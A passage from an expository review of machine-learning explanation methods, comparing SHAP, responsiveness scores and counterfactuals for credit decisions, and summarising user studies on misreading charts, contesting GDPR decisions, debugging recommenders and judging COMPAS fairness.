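| German credit, XGBoost | 68.2% | 0.9% | 32.7% |
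| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 53.2% | 66.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0% | 56.7% | 69.4% |

The first column of percentages shows the best that any list of features could do, so some lists would be useless whichever method produced them. With XGBoost on the home equity data, 82.3% of rejected applicants saw no feature that could help them on its own, but for 74.7% no such feature existed. More than half couldn't have reversed the decision by any combination of changes. SHAP did much worse on the German credit data, where almost everyone whom a single change could have helped saw no such feature in their list. Only 9 of the 36 features in that dataset can change, and removing the rest from the list solved about half of the problem.

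Knowing that a feature could change the outcome may be of little use without knowing the direction and size of the change needed. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with finer measurements, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The XGBoost model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could have got the loan only by earning at least 581 less, whereas most people who saw "income" on a list of reasons would try to earn more.

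By construction, lists based on responsiveness scores contain only features that can reverse the decision. But the scores rest on minimal assumptions about what people can do. Nothing in the data rules out a large pay rise, for example, so an applicant may still be unable to make the change. A feature that nobody can change may also be what an applicant needs to know about. If age was a major reason for the rejection, that could be grounds for a discrimination complaint.

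A responsiveness score is a local explanation because the change that would help differs from person to person. Neither a global ranking of features nor SHAP values can identify that change.

### Answers that people read into a chart

People may not notice that a chart can't answer a what-if question. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. Each person saw four kinds:

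- a global bar chart of feature importance
- a plot of how one person's prediction would change with two of the features
- a counterfactual statement, giving new values that would have put a person in the low-risk class
- the model itself, either a decision tree or a logistic regression.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. The bar chart, for example, showed only how much each feature mattered, so participants could not use it to judge the statement that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk.

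With the bar chart, 68% of participants judged the answerable statement correctly, but far fewer recognised the unanswerable one. The best result on unanswerable statements was only 39%, for the counterfactual, and the bar chart's was significantly lower. Participants who wrongly gave a definite answer about the bar chart were also more confident than those who recognised that the statement was unanswerable.

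Some of them may have been using common sense, since a higher body mass index usually means a higher risk of disease. The question asked what they could infer from the explanation, but people outside an experiment would also use what they already know, and would often be right. The danger is greater with features whose effect has no obvious direction.

None of these explanations used SHAP. The bar chart showed the sizes of the logistic regression's coefficients, or a standard importance measure for the tree. SHAP's global bar chart looks much the same and also leaves out direction, so it probably leads to the same mistake. Most participants in the experiments by Collaris and colleagues made that mistake with local SHAP charts.

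The counterfactual and the two-feature plot did answer what-if questions, but many participants wrongly assumed that the two features shown were the most important ones for that person. A lender that tells an applicant what to change should therefore explain that those features weren't necessarily the main reasons for the decision.

### Contesting a decision

An applicant who thinks the decision was wrong needs to know which facts the model relied on, whether those facts are correct, and whether it was fair to use them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions, but it is less clear what sort of explanation they need to do so.

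State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) put this question to legal experts on the GDPR in *The explanation dialogues*. They contacted about thirty, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts imagined they were advising a bank whose random forest had rejected two customers, one correctly and one by mistake. For each customer, every expert saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations: SHAP values, DiCE (which lists changes that would reverse the decision), and LORE (which gives a rule for the decision and another for the opposite outcome).

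The experts found the global SHAP chart the least helpful. It described the model in general, but they wanted to know how the customer's own details had affected the result. One didn't see how anyone could use it to argue that a particular person was creditworthy. Another suspected it was misleading because it seemed to suggest that moving money between accounts would improve a customer's chances. Overall, the experts thought it inadequate both for contesting the decision and for checking that it was lawful and fair.

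Eight experts saw the local SHAP charts, and their comments ranged from "somewhat useful" to "uninformative" and "too difficult for me". They were evenly split on whether a customer could use the charts to contest a decision. One thought that customers would at least "know where to further inquire", and that they could contest a decision without fully understanding the explanation. If the bank has wrongly recorded a missed payment, for example, the customer could see from a large SHAP value for missed payments that this record is worth checking. The bank would have to run the model again to find out whether correcting the record would change the decision.

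Most of the experts thought local SHAP values were inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. A SHAP value shows that the model used a fact but doesn't justify using it, and some experts asked for that justification in the interviews. DiCE did slightly better than SHAP for contesting decisions, but one expert pointed out that advice on becoming more creditworthy doesn't help someone assess whether they suffered discrimination.

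In the questionnaire, the experts preferred local explanations to the global one. Two interviewees wanted both, and one suggested "global before and local afterwards". Their answers were similar whether the bank had rejected the customer correctly or by mistake.

This small study collected opinions, and nobody tried to use the explanations to contest a decision. Different experts saw different local explanations, so only four saw LORE. The main complaint about the global chart doesn't depend on the number of experts, though, because people can't check the facts of their own case against a chart that doesn't contain them.

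### Finding faults in a model

Developers and auditors look for errors that affect more than one person. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2022) reported two experiments on this, each with 30 computer-science researchers. The system recommended research papers using a linear model that gave each word or two-word phrase a weight. The global explanation listed the 80 terms with the highest weights. The local explanation listed the two to four terms that contributed most to one paper's recommendation. The local method wasn't SHAP, but it was similar because each contribution was the term's weight multiplied by a measure of its prominence in the paper.

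In the first experiment, participants spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed of papers on a topic of their choice. Fifteen used the local and global explanations one at a time, and the other fifteen had both together. Those with both together were more confident that they could explain how the system should change (p = .015 compared with global alone and p = .030 compared with local alone), but neither difference was significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. The ratings also measured only confidence, so they don't show that anyone's suggestions were better.

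The second experiment didn't confirm the advantage of having both explanations. It also tested whether participants could spot irrelevant papers in a feed and recognise relevant papers that the system would rank too low. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the explanations. On one of the two feeds, people with only the global explanation were faster at both tasks than people with both explanations. However, the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, the difference didn't appear on the other feed, and a follow-up study with time limits found no clear advantage for any explanation.

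There is still good reason to think a global explanation would help with missing papers. The feed where it seemed to help was about misinformation on social media, but the model had learned to favour papers on coronavirus. A reader could see this from the word "covid" near the top of the global list. Someone with only local explanations would have to notice the same word under one paper after another, and would see no explanation for the papers the system had left out.

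Unfair treatment of individuals may be easier to see in local explanations. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The model was a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data, with race as a feature. Half of the participants saw a version corrected to reduce racial bias.

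Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, none of which used SHAP. Of the two global kinds, one showed the weight of every feature and the other showed the share of past defendants in each category who had reoffended. Of the two local kinds, one described what had happened with identical or similar defendants, and the other listed changes that would reverse the prediction, such as "If Nolan had been 'Caucasian'". Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. Changing only the defendant's race would have reversed two of the six.

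Participants rated those two predictions as less fair than the others, and the gap was larger with local explanations. The evidence for this difference is moderate. The type of explanation had only a marginally significant overall effect on the gap, but the gap was significantly larger for the list of changes than for the feature weights (p = .02). The list of changes had its strongest effect among people who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third of participants thought using race was fair or were neutral. Global explanations made the model seem fairer to people who already trusted machine learning, which is a drawback if the model is biased.

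The list of changes had an obvious advantage because it showed directly that race had decided the outcome. Local SHAP values wouldn't have shown this. The model is additive in log-odds, so race would get the same SHAP value for every defendant of the same race, whether or not it changed the prediction. To find out, readers would have to compare that value with the defendant's distance from the cut-off. For the uncorrected model, race could reverse a prediction only when the probability was within about four percentage points of 50%.

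Dodge and colleagues suggest using global explanations to evaluate the model and local ones to examine individual cases, but an auditor would also need to know which cases to examine. The researchers found the cases where race alone decided the prediction by changing each defendant's race in the data and running the model again. There were only 23, compared with 992 where it didn't, and the experiment deliberately showed far more of them than random selection would have. A global display that averaged over everyone could also miss these cases, as with the group differences in Herbinger and colleagues' COMPAS model.
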